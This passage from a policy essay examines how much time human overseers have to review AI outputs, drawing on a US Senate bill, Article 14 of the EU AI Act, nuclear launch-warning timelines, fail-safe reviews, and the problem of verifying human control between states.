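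A bill that the Senate Armed Services Committee approved that same month is more specific. Its main requirements, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), are that operators be able to supervise a system, stop it and take manual control, and that the system record the data and logic behind its choice of targets. The bill would forbid using AI for any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon, though not for choosing nuclear targets. It would also create a register of failures and near misses.

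That register could matter more for review time than any of the bill's definitions, because investigators could use it to learn how long operators had before each error. But the office that would test the weapons faces a proposed budget cut of two-thirds.

### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act (2024) describes the overseer's task in the most detail. It covers "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants or act as safety components in electricity supply. It would probably not cover the hospital's network agent or the shop's refund assistant.

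A high-risk system must be designed so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people in charge must be able to:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and notice when it behaves abnormally;
- remain aware of automation bias;
- interpret the output correctly;
- ignore, override or reverse the output;
- stop the system safely.

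Another article requires the organisation using the system to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Together these rules cover much of what a meaningful review needs, but they include nothing about time.

The Act comes closest to doing so in its rule on identifying people remotely by their faces or other physical features. Two competent people must separately confirm a match before anybody acts on it, with some exceptions for police and border authorities. An explanatory passage at the front of the Act addresses how long this double check takes, but only to add that it should not cause unnecessary delays.

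None of these duties applies yet. An amendment in force since July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses the Act lists as high-risk, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products already covered by EU safety rules (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). The Act also excludes systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, so Europe's most detailed rules on human oversight will not cover missile warning or the selection of bombing targets.

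### What a ten-second approval would satisfy

Suppose a company uses AI to reject job applicants, and a recruiter has to confirm each rejection. Reading an application properly takes three minutes, so a careful recruiter could confirm 20 an hour. The company expects 360, which leaves ten seconds for each. The recruiter has the right training, can override the AI and has a stop button, so on paper the company has met every item in Article 14.

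A regulator could still object that the oversight is not effective because nobody can interpret an output correctly in ten seconds. This is a reasonable reading of the Act, and the evidence might be easy to find, because high-risk systems must keep logs. If the logs show when the recruiter opened and closed each case, an inspector could calculate the average review time. But the company could reply that Article 14 mainly governs how the system is designed, and that the design allowed a longer review. Until a court or regulator decides, companies can choose the reading that suits them.

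The nuclear commitments give even less basis for objecting to a rushed decision, because a president who approves a launch in ten seconds has still literally kept human control.

A fixed minimum review time would cause problems of its own. If the law required a president to wait five minutes after receiving a warning, the wait would outlast the review window for an attack by submarine missiles, which Marsh put at three minutes or less. The rule would in effect force the president to absorb such an attack before ordering any response. Some critics of launch on warning would welcome that, but it would be a major decision about deterrence made through a rule about AI. The recruiter could easily evade a three-minute minimum by leaving each case open while doing something else.

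Regulating how well reviewers catch errors would make more sense. A regulator could require the company to test the recruiter with planted errors, at the normal pace of work, and report the results. A company that wanted ten-second reviews would then have to show that its staff could catch errors in that time.

### Proposals to give the commitments content

The Nuclear Threat Initiative wants every nuclear-armed state to hold fail-safe reviews, which are independent, regular and comprehensive checks that its weapons are as safe as possible from accidental, mistaken or unauthorised use. ("Fail-safe" here means more than a system that holds back when orders stop.) The organisation's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* (September 2026) argues that AI undermines assumptions behind earlier reviews, including that systems behave largely as designed and that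 engineers can test them adequately. It also argues that human control may mean little if AI has shortened the time to decide so much that leaders must rely on AI to keep up.

Such reviews could supply what the legal texts lack. Reviewers with access to secret systems could time each step from detection to decision, find out which steps use AI, and run drills in which the AI's assessment is wrong. But governments can ignore the findings or keep them secret. In 1980, officials investigated the false missile warnings thoroughly and still failed to prevent new ones.

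In *AI and Nuclear Command*, published in the Arms Control Association's journal Arms Control Today in November 2026, Darryl Scarborough called for security agreements between states that turn the broad principle of human control into operational safeguards. An officer must be able to follow such a safeguard, and an inspector must be able to test it. A requirement to keep a direct line to the radars that bypasses the AI meets this standard, but a general instruction to keep a human in control does not.

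Another possible safeguard is a limit on AI outputs that nobody can check in time. Participants in a workshop that the Federation of American Scientists (2025) reported on were less worried about AI outputs that people can check without time pressure than about outputs meant for rapid decisions that people cannot check. This suggests a rule:

use the output only if time to check it ≤ review window

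If officers need six minutes to check an AI assessment against the original sensor data, the rule would allow the assessment for land-based missiles, where the president would have at least 14 minutes by Marsh's estimates, but forbid it for submarine missiles.

The rule has a drawback, because AI may be most useful when people have the least time. In *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis*, Agahi (2026) notes that AI could improve how warning systems process, verify and present information. Even AI assessments that nobody can check might be right more often than those of a hurried officer. The case for the rule is therefore strongest where the AI's output could lead to a launch, and weak where it leads only to a precaution such as moving the president to safety.

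An article in War on the Rocks proposes going beyond pledges of human oversight and setting a numerical limit on the probability of an accidental launch. This would focus attention on the outcome, but nobody could measure the probability directly. A country would need about 3,000 years without an accidental launch to show with 95 per cent confidence that the risk is below one in 1,000 a year. Engineers would have to rely on models such as the one by Barrett and colleagues, which produce very uncertain estimates. Limits on things people can measure, such as the number of false alarms or the time officers take to resolve them, would be easier to enforce.

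### Politics and verification

Perry World House argues that AI's military consequences depend more on how armed forces build AI into their training, doctrine and routines than on the abilities of any one model. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* similarly advises governments to judge the risks of AI in the context of a country's wider nuclear posture.

This view is persuasive about time. A president who gave up launch on warning could gain hours or days to decide, far more than any restriction on software could provide. Political decisions do less to fix bad evidence. After riding out an attack, the president would still need to know who had launched it, and might still depend on an AI system's answer.

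Politics also limits what governments can agree to. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear forces, expired in February 2026 without a successor. Perry World House doubts that the old model of arms control between two superpowers can work for three, but sees more room for cooperation on AI than on most other nuclear matters.

The main objection to any such agreement is that nobody could verify it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration* warns that countries may have no means of verifying human control over each other's nuclear weapons. Countries can count missile silos by satellite, but they cannot see whether an officer checked an AI assessment or merely accepted it. Inspectors would need access to the most secret parts of the command system, and engineers could change the software after the inspectors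 left.

This objection is weaker against some commitments than others. A government has its own reasons not to let software start a nuclear war, so it might keep a ban on AI launch decisions even if nobody could check. But a state that secretly broke a limit on fast AI assessments might gain several minutes in a crisis. Its rival would know this and might break the limit too.

According to Perry World House, some standards and tests for military AI are already public because much of it comes from private companies, so negotiators could refer to them without revealing secret programmes. That would help states agree on what a safeguard means, but would not prove that anyone was using it.

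Fail-safe reviews largely avoid the verification problem because each country inspects its own systems and benefits from finding their faults, whatever its rivals do. Verification is also much easier for civilian AI. A European regulator can demand a company's logs, question the recruiter and repeat the test with planted errors, none of which the United States could do in a Russian or Chinese command post.
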